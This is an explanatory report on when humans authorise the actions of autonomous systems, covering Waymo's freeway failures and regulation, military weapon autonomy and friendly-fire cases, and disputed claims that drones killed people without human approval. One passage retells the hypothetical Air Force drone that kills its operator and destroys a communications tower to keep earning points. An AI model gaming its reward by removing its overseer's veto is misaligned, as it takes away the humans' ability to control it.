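Remote assistance can't help much if the software never detects that it has a problem. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed sections of freeway. One night near San Francisco, seven of them passed between the cones that marked a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another filing by the company, says the software either failed to recognise the construction zones or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards.

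Waymo paused its freeway service and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It changed the software and made remote staff better able to help once a car had entered a construction zone. That help could limit the damage, but it comes only after the car is already among the workers. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

On 5 November three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. From 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The department said that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone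 incidents* (2026). The ban stays in place until Waymo shows that its corrections are effective.

Waymo says the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It has since suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but still provides over half a million trips a week on surface streets.

### Are robotaxis safer on average?

Waymo's driverless cars are probably safer than human drivers, although most of the evidence comes from Waymo. The company claims that, on trips with no one behind the wheel, its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers would have over the same distance. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, which avoids arguments about blame. Waymo's *New Study* breaks the comparison down into 11 types of crash and has passed review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. But Waymo supplied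 the analysis, and the result depends on choosing human drivers who faced similar roads and on estimating how many of their crashes went unreported.

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, but that accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year because many more of them were on the road. Neither figure measures how bad the crashes were. Of the collisions that Waymo reports to the federal government, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 43 percent changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph, which usually means a dent or a scratch.

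These figures make a good case against requiring a human to approve ordinary driving. The cars seem to crash less than people do, and waiting for approval would also cause harm. The figures also give a regulator a reason to license the service, and a licence is a form of advance authorisation.

Crash statistics do not show whether the limits of a driverless car's authorisation are in the right place. When CBS News asked Waymo about its cars illegally passing school buses, the company replied that it had achieved a fivefold reduction in injury crashes and had twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Both claims may be true, but a car that illegally passes a bus without hitting a child adds nothing to a crash rate. A low crash rate can hide a recurring error in an uncommon situation, especially if the error has not yet hurt anyone.

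A single software error can also affect a whole fleet. Five human drivers passed the bus in Austin, each making a separate mistake, whereas the August 2025 release put the same fault into about 3,000 cars. The staff who approved the release did not know what it would do near a school bus, and they could not have learned this from the crash rate in the months before.

### What different countries require

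Germany defines the remote human's job most clearly. Its Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, requires a driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line. The vehicle must enter a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre, and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data are sufficient to judge it and it would not endanger traffic. Even with approval, the vehicle must not carry out the manoeuvre if doing so would put people at risk.

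This rule comes close to timely authorisation, because the vehicle waits for approval and the approver has to be able to judge the situation. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, so the rule offers no protection when the software fails to notice a problem. It might have helped in Austin, where the agent answered a question of fact. An agent who had to approve driving past a stopped school bus might have looked more carefully. But a German supervisor facing hundreds of requests in a power cut would fall behind as quickly as Waymo's agents did.

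The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on who is responsible. A vehicle counts as driving itself only if no individual is controlling it, or monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. A company therefore cannot make up for weak software by having someone watch a screen, ready to brake. For journeys with no one in charge inside the vehicle, the Act makes licensed operators responsible for detecting and responding to problems. Vehicles must meet the safety standard of "careful and competent human drivers", which is higher than that of the average driver. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

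California's newest rules address several of the failures described above. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced them on 28 April, though some provisions take effect later. They set licensing and training standards for remote staff, for which Markey's office found no federal standards. Companies must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless vehicles, and companies must then direct their cars to leave within two minutes. The rules also let the DMV restrict where a company operates without shutting it down entirely, as it did with the freeways.

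The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency workers, though, and the announcement contains no equivalent for requests from the cars. The DMV's examples of data that companies must report include system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, but not requests for remote assistance.

The United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts, which AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) identifies as UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation. Two are needed because countries belong to different vehicle treaties. Regulation No. 185 suits countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, while the Global Technical Regulation suits countries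 such as the United States, which write the requirements into their own law. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026) expected the framework to enter into force in January 2027.

Regulation 157, with its ten-second wait, relies on a driver in the seat. The new rules require the system to perform the entire driving task safely. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft Global Technical Regulation sets no single performance threshold. A manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. It must also run an audited safety management system, record safety data and monitor its vehicles after they go on sale.

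A safety case can cover what a fixed threshold would miss, such as what a fleet does when every car needs help at once. It also lets the manufacturer propose when a car should ask a human and how long it can wait, so the protection depends on regulators who can find the weak points in the manufacturer's argument.

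## At what point does a human authorise a strike by an autonomous weapon?

A weapon in flight often can't stop and wait for a human's answer, as a robotaxi usually can, so a person has to authorise its attack in advance. Depending on the weapon, the last human decision may come moments before the strike, hours before it, or before there is any target.

### From search to strike

An attack has roughly seven steps. People or machines search an area, detect an object or signal, identify it, select it as a target, decide whether to attack, fire, and assess the result. Identifying an object is easy to confuse with deciding to attack it. A soldier may correctly identify an enemy truck and still hold fire because a family is standing beside it. As Anews points out, the law of armed conflict requires attackers to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and a correct identification doesn't settle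 whether an attack would meet that requirement.

The table gives a simplified picture of who performs each step for four types of weapon.

| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Drone that locks on | Harpy | Phalanx in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Person | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Detect | Person | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Person | Person | Machine | Machine |
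| Select | Person | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Decide | Person | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Fire | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Assess | Person | Person, afterwards | Person, afterwards | Machine |
| **Last human decision before impact** | **To strike this target, now** | **To lock on to this target** | **To launch into this area** | **To switch the mode on** |

The pilot of a remotely piloted drone watches its video and can call off the attack until very late. The operator of a drone that locks on selects a target on the screen, and the drone then steers itself into the target, much as the AMRAAM missile described earlier completes an attack that a pilot has begun.

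Harpy is a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. It homes in on radar signals. Its Israeli manufacturer, IAI (2025), calls it "fully autonomous" and says it searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars.

Phalanx is a gun that protects a ship from missiles that have got past its other defences. According to the U.S. Navy, it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets by itself, then assess whether it has destroyed them. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers its last 6 kilometres in 20 seconds. An alert sailor might have time to approve one shot, but probably not a separate shot at each of several missiles arriving together. The crew can switch the gun off, so they are at least nominally on the loop.

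The last human decision can come at different points even with the same hardware. C-RAM, the Army gun, is a land version of Phalanx in which an operator certifies each target. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* describes a smaller weapon that combines Harpy's ability to home in on radars with a camera for a human operator. For a munition with both kinds of sensor, IAI lets the user choose between a man in the loop and fully autonomous operation, and a bystander could not tell from the weapon which setting was in use. IAI also offers the ability to abort an attack and try again.

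### Why jamming pushes drones toward autonomy

A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link that carries pictures to the pilot and commands back. A jammer drowns out that link with noise on the same frequencies. It works best just before the strike, when the drone is far from its pilot and close to the target, which may have a jammer. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

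In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal at the drone is (10,000 ÷ 500)² = 400 times as strong as the pilot's. Better antennas and changes of frequency help the pilot, but the defender starts with a large advantage.

Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres per second and loses its link 400 metres from a moving vehicle. It needs 20 seconds to cover that distance. In that time, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second will travel 200 metres, so the drone will probably miss unless it can follow the vehicle by itself. Some drones avoid the problem by trailing an optical fibre, which radio noise can't jam, but the fibre adds weight and limits their range.

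Onboard guidance of this kind is a fairly modest form of autonomy, because a person has chosen the vehicle to strike. But the operator can no longer call the drone off during those 20 seconds, even if the vehicle stops beside a bus.

A drone that can recognise a vehicle well enough to follow it already has a camera and a processor, so it is a short technical step to give it software that searches for another vehicle when it loses the first. Jamming gives armies a reason to want this too, since a pilot who has lost contact with a drone cannot give it a new target.

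### Authorising an area instead of a target

An operator who authorises an attack on a particular truck can look at it and its surroundings, but one who authorises attacks on a type of target within an area has to predict what will turn up there. According to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, Harpy patrols its assigned area and attacks any hostile radar switched on nearby. IAI advertises that users can launch it without knowing where the target is. They may not know whether there will be a target, and the enemy's radar crew effectively choose when the strike happens by turning on their equipment.

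The prediction gets harder the longer the weapon stays in the air. Palladyne AI, a company that markets Harpy, gives a mission time of up to nine hours, compared with 20 seconds in the jamming example. In nine hours, a mobile radar can move next to a hospital, friendly troops can advance into the area, or the two sides can agree a ceasefire.

If each hour of flight carries a 1 percent chance that a target appears which the person who launched the weapon would have refused to attack, the chance over nine hours is 1 − 0.99⁹, or almost 9 percent. The 1 percent is invented, and the true figure could be far lower over an empty desert or far higher over a city. But in any given place, a longer flight makes it more likely that the weapon will encounter a target that person would not have authorised.

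Radars are about the most suitable targets for this sort of authorisation because they are mostly military equipment, they emit signals that a sensor can recognise, and a commander can choose an area with few civilians in it. An instruction to attack "vehicles" would cover far more objects that should not be attacked. Even with radars, a sensor that detects only the signal cannot detect people standing next to the antenna.

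### Two aircraft that Patriot took for missiles

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

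Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. The Army's early guidance told crews not to use automatic mode, but they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and Hawley thinks the experience made the Army complacent.

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, reports that the aircraft's flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars as Harpy does. The battery sent the Tornado an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply,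 most likely because the aircraft's transponder had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

A human authorised this shot, but the crew had little information to judge it by. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They also didn't have the codes for a second type of friend-or-foe query. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had delayed, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

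The inquiry also criticised the criteria, set long before, that Patriot used to identify anti-radiation missiles. They covered models from all over the world, when they could have covered only those Iraq was known to have. Like a Harpy user who names a type of target, the people who set the criteria had authorised a class of attacks, and they had made that class too broad.

After the loss, commanders put Patriot launchers on standby. Hawley says they apparently wanted a second look before the system fired. In April this improvised approval step failed. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the crews to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher that returned to ready would fire, and the first one available did. As there was no ballistic missile,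 the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

US Central Command had a simpler explanation. It concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If so, the extra checks added very little, because all three groups made the same mistake. Hawley describes a stranger failure, in which the officer authorised a launch without realising it.

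An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and attributes it to hindsight. He says the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. A general who later asked for Hawley's help described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### One error in 20,000 flights

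The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, even though two mistaken engagements in 41,000 flights is an error rate of only about one in 20,000. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very rare error can account for a large share of engagements. An operator who trusts the system because it is nearly always right about aircraft in general can therefore be much too confident that a particular target is hostile.

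The Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also said that the friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

A ban on shooting at aircraft would not have saved either aircrew. The Board notes that Patriot already had no air-defence role in this war, and Patriot crews fired because they believed their targets were missiles. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, wanted tighter rules, and in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* he reasonably asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the skies. The narrower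 criteria that the British inquiry wanted would have dealt more directly than a ban with the Tornado's misclassification.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Hawley says that there is often too little time to get approval when a ballistic missile is incoming, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq had no more missiles for it to intercept.

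### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Their captain, Will Rogers, authorised the shot himself, and 290 people died. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with the data that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had recorded.

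| Time (GMT) | Aegis data | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft detected 47 nautical miles away | Treat it as unidentified and assume it is hostile |
| 06:50 | No military identification signal from the aircraft | An operator reports one, and others hear "F-14" |
| 06:51 | 28 miles away, closing | Tell the regional commander they intend to fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | Climbing through 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire at 20 miles |
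| 06:53 | Still climbing | An operator begins to report that it is descending |
| 06:54 | Still climbing | Rogers turns the firing key |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned air corridor.

The military signal may have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his equipment pointed there. The false reports of a descent are harder to explain, since the console of the man who made them would have shown the aircraft climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that under stress he had unconsciously made the evidence fit the attack he expected. Captain Rogers's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking his own console, and the large screens Rogers used could not show altitude in real time.

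Rogers made his decision about 3 minutes 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat, and he was occupied with the gunboats for most of that time. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, and thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this report alone was decisive, because so much else was uncertain and so little time was left.

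The investigators found no negligence by the crew and said that Iran shared responsibility. The US military was judging its own officers, so its findings on blame deserve more scepticism than the recorded data, which do not reflect well on the crew.

According to the investigators, Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data Aegis recorded. But Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, as Crowe pointed out. If it had been programmed to fire automatically at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and did not answer repeated warnings, as the airliner did, it could also have fired, perhaps sooner.

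A human decision was not enough of a safeguard in either case. The Patriot crew in Kuwait accepted a wrong classification, and the Vincennes crew overlooked correct data. But these cases probably make human judgement look worse than it is, because a correct refusal to fire leaves no wreckage and seldom leads to an inquiry. Even Rogers held fire at 20 miles, against his adviser's request, because he had no electronic evidence to confirm the threat.

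Friendly-fire incidents continue. Janes reports that in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and that both aviators ejected safely. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic, and describes the added stress on the cruiser's crew after Houthi forces attacked earlier than expected.

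Several of the inquiries' proposed remedies would take effect before anyone has to decide whether to fire. The Vincennes investigators wanted airliners to climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, because a warship's crew was unlikely to see an aircraft at that height as a threat. The commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry called for a friend-or-foe check on every aircraft after take-off, which could have revealed the fault while the crew still had time to follow the procedure for it. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. With these measures, fewer friendly aircraft would look like targets, though operators would have no more time to think.

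## Has a drone killed people without a human approving the target?

A drone has probably killed people without a human approving the target, but the public evidence doesn't prove it. The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. People chose a petrol station to attack and, according to Ukrainian investigators, left software to choose what to hit there. The drone missed and killed three civilians. Only a Ukrainian manufacturer has directly claimed that a drone killed people its own software had picked out, and nobody at his company saw it happen.

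### What would prove it

To prove such a killing, an investigator would need to show that the drone was in a mode in which software selects the target, and that no person approved that target, for instance because the drone had no link to an operator. The investigator would also need to show that this attack, and not another weapon, caused the death.

Whether the drone chose its own target is the hardest thing to show, because that depends on its software, which an explosion may destroy. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* notes that a drone that locks on to a target chosen by its operator can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that chooses for itself. A missing antenna is good evidence that the drone had no radio link, but it doesn't prove that the drone chose its target, because an operator could have controlled it through an optical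 fibre or sent it to preset coordinates without any link.

Deaths are much harder to establish at a front line than in a city, because outsiders cannot go to the front and several weapons may hit the same ground in a day. The army that launched the drone may know whether it killed anyone and whether a human approved the target, but it has little reason to publish this. The army under attack has the wreckage, but it also has a motive to make its enemy look reckless.

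### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021, news outlets around the world reported that a Turkish drone had attacked soldiers in Libya by itself the year before. The drone was the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition with four rotors, made by the state-owned company STM. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating the attack as fact, then added that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died.

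The reports relied on a paragraph by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on the country. The paragraph describes the retreat of forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander who had besieged Tripoli. The Panel writes that unmanned combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions "hunted down and remotely engaged" his convoys and troops. Because of the "or", the sentence does not attribute any particular strike to a Kargu-2.

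In the next sentence, the Panel states that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. It doesn't describe an occasion when one of them attacked this way, or explain in that paragraph how it knew about the programming.

The date is also vague. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) puts the likely use in March 2020, but the offensive that led to the retreat was not announced until 27 March. According to its list of embargo violations, the Panel identified the transfer of Kargu-2s on 27 May.

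The Panel mentions "significant casualties" in the following paragraph, but the sentence refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. In an analysis that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces in its online casebook, The Verge applies the phrase to his forces in general. But it notes that the Panel never says outright that the drones killed anyone. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute, interprets the report the same way.

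STM denied the story. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that the drone attacks only when an operator presses a button, according to the EurAsian Times. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, says that Turkey could field an autonomous version, but that people control both the flight to the target and the final order. Unnamed Turkish military sources, however, told Al-Monitor that the Kargu-2 flew itself to the area and that operators then decided on the strikes.

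These denials deserve limited weight, since the Panel was accusing Turkey of breaking an arms embargo and STM had a product to sell. Even without them, the Kargu-2's presence in Libya doesn't show how it was used, because it can fly under manual control or steer itself by machine vision. The Panel's paragraph is reasonable evidence that weapons with autonomous functions were present in the war, but weak evidence that one of them killed anyone.

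### The simulated drone that "killed its operator"

A more alarming story turned out to describe events that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said the drone killed its operator for forbidding a strike, because the order kept it from earning points. In his account, after the drone was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

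Within days Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken. He had been describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The Air Force also denied running one. No drone, real or simulated, did what the headlines described, but the scenario is still a fair illustration of how a badly chosen reward can make an operator's veto an obstacle to earning it.

### Following a target and choosing one

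Most of the "AI drones" in Ukraine, like the drone in the previous section's jamming example, lock on to a target that an operator has chosen. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until the summer of 2026, praises one version, "pixel-lock", in Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*. With pixel-lock, the drone fixes on a specific part of the target.

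This kind of guidance is now routine. Hindustan Times reports Ukrainian defence ministry figures showing that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September. In ministry tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. The ministry said that a human decides to use the technology. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells a guidance module from $150 and claims that it raises hit rates two to five times. Even if the firm overstates the improvement, a much smaller one would still cover the module's price.

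The share of an attack that is automated is a poor guide to who chose the target. Fedorov has said that Ukrainian interceptor drones automate up to 95 percent of an engagement with a Russian attack drone. The operator still selects the target and authorises the attack, according to the Odessa Journal.

Firstpost's *Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, describes a swarm of three drones that decided among themselves when to strike a Russian position. They were already flying towards that position, so the account is mainly evidence that software chose the timing of the strike.

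### Ukraine's "Terminator mode" test

The ten drones near Bakhmut, mentioned at the start, belong to the other category. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, described the 2024 test of the drones in what he called "Terminator mode". AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." He said there was no connection to the drones and no video, and that his company had not repeated the trial.

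If there was no video, nobody watched the drones strike. According to AI Directory, a summary of the New Scientist report, piloted drones later checked the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. That may well be right, but artillery, mines or other drones could also have killed two soldiers in what was one of the most heavily contested parts of the front. A search of the area just before launch or fragments of the autonomous drones beside the bodies would have supported the team's conclusion, but the published accounts mention neither.

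Without a link to its operator, the drone attacks autonomously but can't send back video, so the best evidence of the attack is lost unless someone sends a second drone with a camera to watch.

Kokhanovskyy makes drones and was speaking at a press event hosted by his country's embassy, so he had an obvious reason to exaggerate what they can do. But he was admitting to something that much of the world wants to ban, and he claimed only two deaths from ten drones, which is a poor advertisement. His claim is credible enough to take seriously, though it is still one man's account. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) rightly includes the words "if confirmed", while the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) presents the claim as fact.

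Other Ukrainians are warier of such weapons. A commander told New Scientist that in his unit a human still picks the target and starts the attack. A developer warns in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that software may be unable to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one if both wear the same uniform.

Fedorov has since confirmed that Ukraine uses such a weapon. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, an interview given after he lost his post, he describes a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot. He says Ukraine had tested it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* reports that the targets were fuel stores and military equipment, and that he said the tests killed no civilians.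 His word is fairly good evidence that the tests happened, since he gained little by admitting them. It is weaker evidence that they killed no civilians, because it is hard to check what a drone hit if it sends back no pictures.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The strongest evidence is the attack on the petrol station. In a New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that Russian operators programmed a Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone, to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, software was meant to choose the exact object to hit, most likely the propane tanks. The drone hit a wall on the way and exploded, killing two men and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student.

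Investigators had more to work with than in Libya or at Bakhmut, but outsiders have checked only part of it.

| Evidence | Who vouches for it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Drones carried cameras but no antennas | Ukrainian investigators | Reporters saw debris from two drones |
| About six drones flew in and none sent radio signals | Ukrainian officials | None reported |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin computer on board | Ukrainian investigators | Nvidia identified it from reporters' photographs |
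| Stored terrain images and code for recognising targets such as propane tanks | Ukrainian officials and drone experts | None reported |

The hardware alone would not prove that a drone chose its own target. The Jetson Orin is a consumer product that costs a few hundred dollars, and it can also run software that follows a target chosen by a person. A drone without an antenna could be flying to fixed coordinates. The code would rule out these explanations, but outsiders know of it only through Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them.

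Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out another gap: the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the New York Times article. Ukrainian officials say they examined it and could read its computer because the Russians had not encrypted it. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones. The drones were quite likely all of the same type, since Ukraine had found drones with a camera, a computer and no antenna before this attack. An independent laboratory could remove most of the doubt by copying the fatal drone's memory and publishing what was on it.

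Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI causing civilian deaths. Her claim is narrower than some headlines. Hindustan Times writes that the operators sent the drone to an area "without designating a target", but in Kramer's account they designated a petrol station and let the software choose an object within it.

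People therefore decided to attack a petrol station in a city about 14 kilometres from the front, and that decision put civilians in danger. The software did not select the people who died. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to steer around a building. A drone with a human-chosen target could have crashed in the same place. An operator watching live video might have turned it away from people sheltering nearby, but only if the operator wanted to, and Russian pilots have killed many civilians with drones they were steering themselves.

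The claims about other Russian drones are weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes a Ukrainian general who says the MS001 "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". But TechSpot lists real-time telemetry among the drone's features, so it has some kind of link, which a person might be using. Ukrainian intelligence has also found an Nvidia computer in a Geran-2, Russia's version of an Iranian attack drone. According to United24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech*, analysts only "believed" that it allowed the drone to recognise targets. The computer is evidence that the drone could run such software, but someone would have to examine the software to confirm that it did.

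### Sudan

Drones have killed far more civilians in Sudan than in any of the incidents above, but there is no good public evidence that software chose the victims. Khaled (2026), in *Drones are Making Sudan's War Even Deadlier for Civilians*, cites a United Nations count of at least 880 civilians killed by drones between January and April 2026, more than 80 percent of civilian deaths in the conflict.

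ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution institute, claims that drone swarms using AI have made coordinated strikes in Sudan "with minimal human oversight". It offers no evidence about the drones' software or their links to operators. It also dates the attack on the town of Kalogi to December 2024, a year earlier than the Sudan Tribune (2026) does.

Investigators' findings about Kalogi suggest that people chose the targets. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) summarises a UN fact-finding mission's report, which describes strikes on a kindergarten, then on the people who came to help, then on a vehicle taking casualties to hospital. The strikes killed 114 people, including around 60 children. An operator watching the scene and attacking again is a much simpler explanation for that sequence than autonomous software, though software could in principle produce it. The mission also estimates that the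 Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary side in the war, received between 350 and 2,000 Colombian contractors, who operated drones and trained fighters. A force with autonomous swarms would have less need for such contractors.

The Emergency Lawyers, a Sudanese rights group, told Khaled that some of the drones carry cameras good enough to distinguish targets, and that the attacks on civilian vehicles may therefore have been deliberate. Better software would not address this concern, because the group is accusing the operators.

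### Targets that software proposes and people approve

Software can also propose whom or what to attack before any weapon is in the air. A human approves each target, so such attacks formally have human approval. But that approval may be a very weak check if the person has only seconds to give it.

In 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

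At that pace, one officer working eight hours a day could get through all 37,000 names in 26 days. The content of the check is more troubling than its speed. If one name in ten is wrong, the officer needs to find it, but confirming that the target is male would not catch a man the software had mistaken for a militant. On this account, the officer answered in time but could not judge whether the target was a militant.

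The Israeli army disputes this description. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible, because such a database can also produce a ranked list of names, and a rule requiring independent examination doesn't show how long analysts spent on it. Several officers gave first-hand accounts of the practice, which are substantial evidence, but the officers were anonymous and outsiders cannot check the 20-second figure. The army could settle the point by releasing records of how long each approval took.

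There is less reporting on the 2026 war with Iran. The US military said it struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that Maven, a Pentagon targeting system, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them. US Central Command has confirmed that its staff used AI tools to sort through data, and says that people made the final decisions. The number of struck targets that software first suggested is not public.

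Striking a thousand targets in a day means one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each decision, so it can't be compared directly with Lavender's 20 seconds. If 50 officers had reviewed targets in parallel, each could have spent 72 minutes per target. Planners may also have approved many fixed targets, such as air bases, months before the war, leaving far more time for the situation at the target to change than a Harpy's nine hours.

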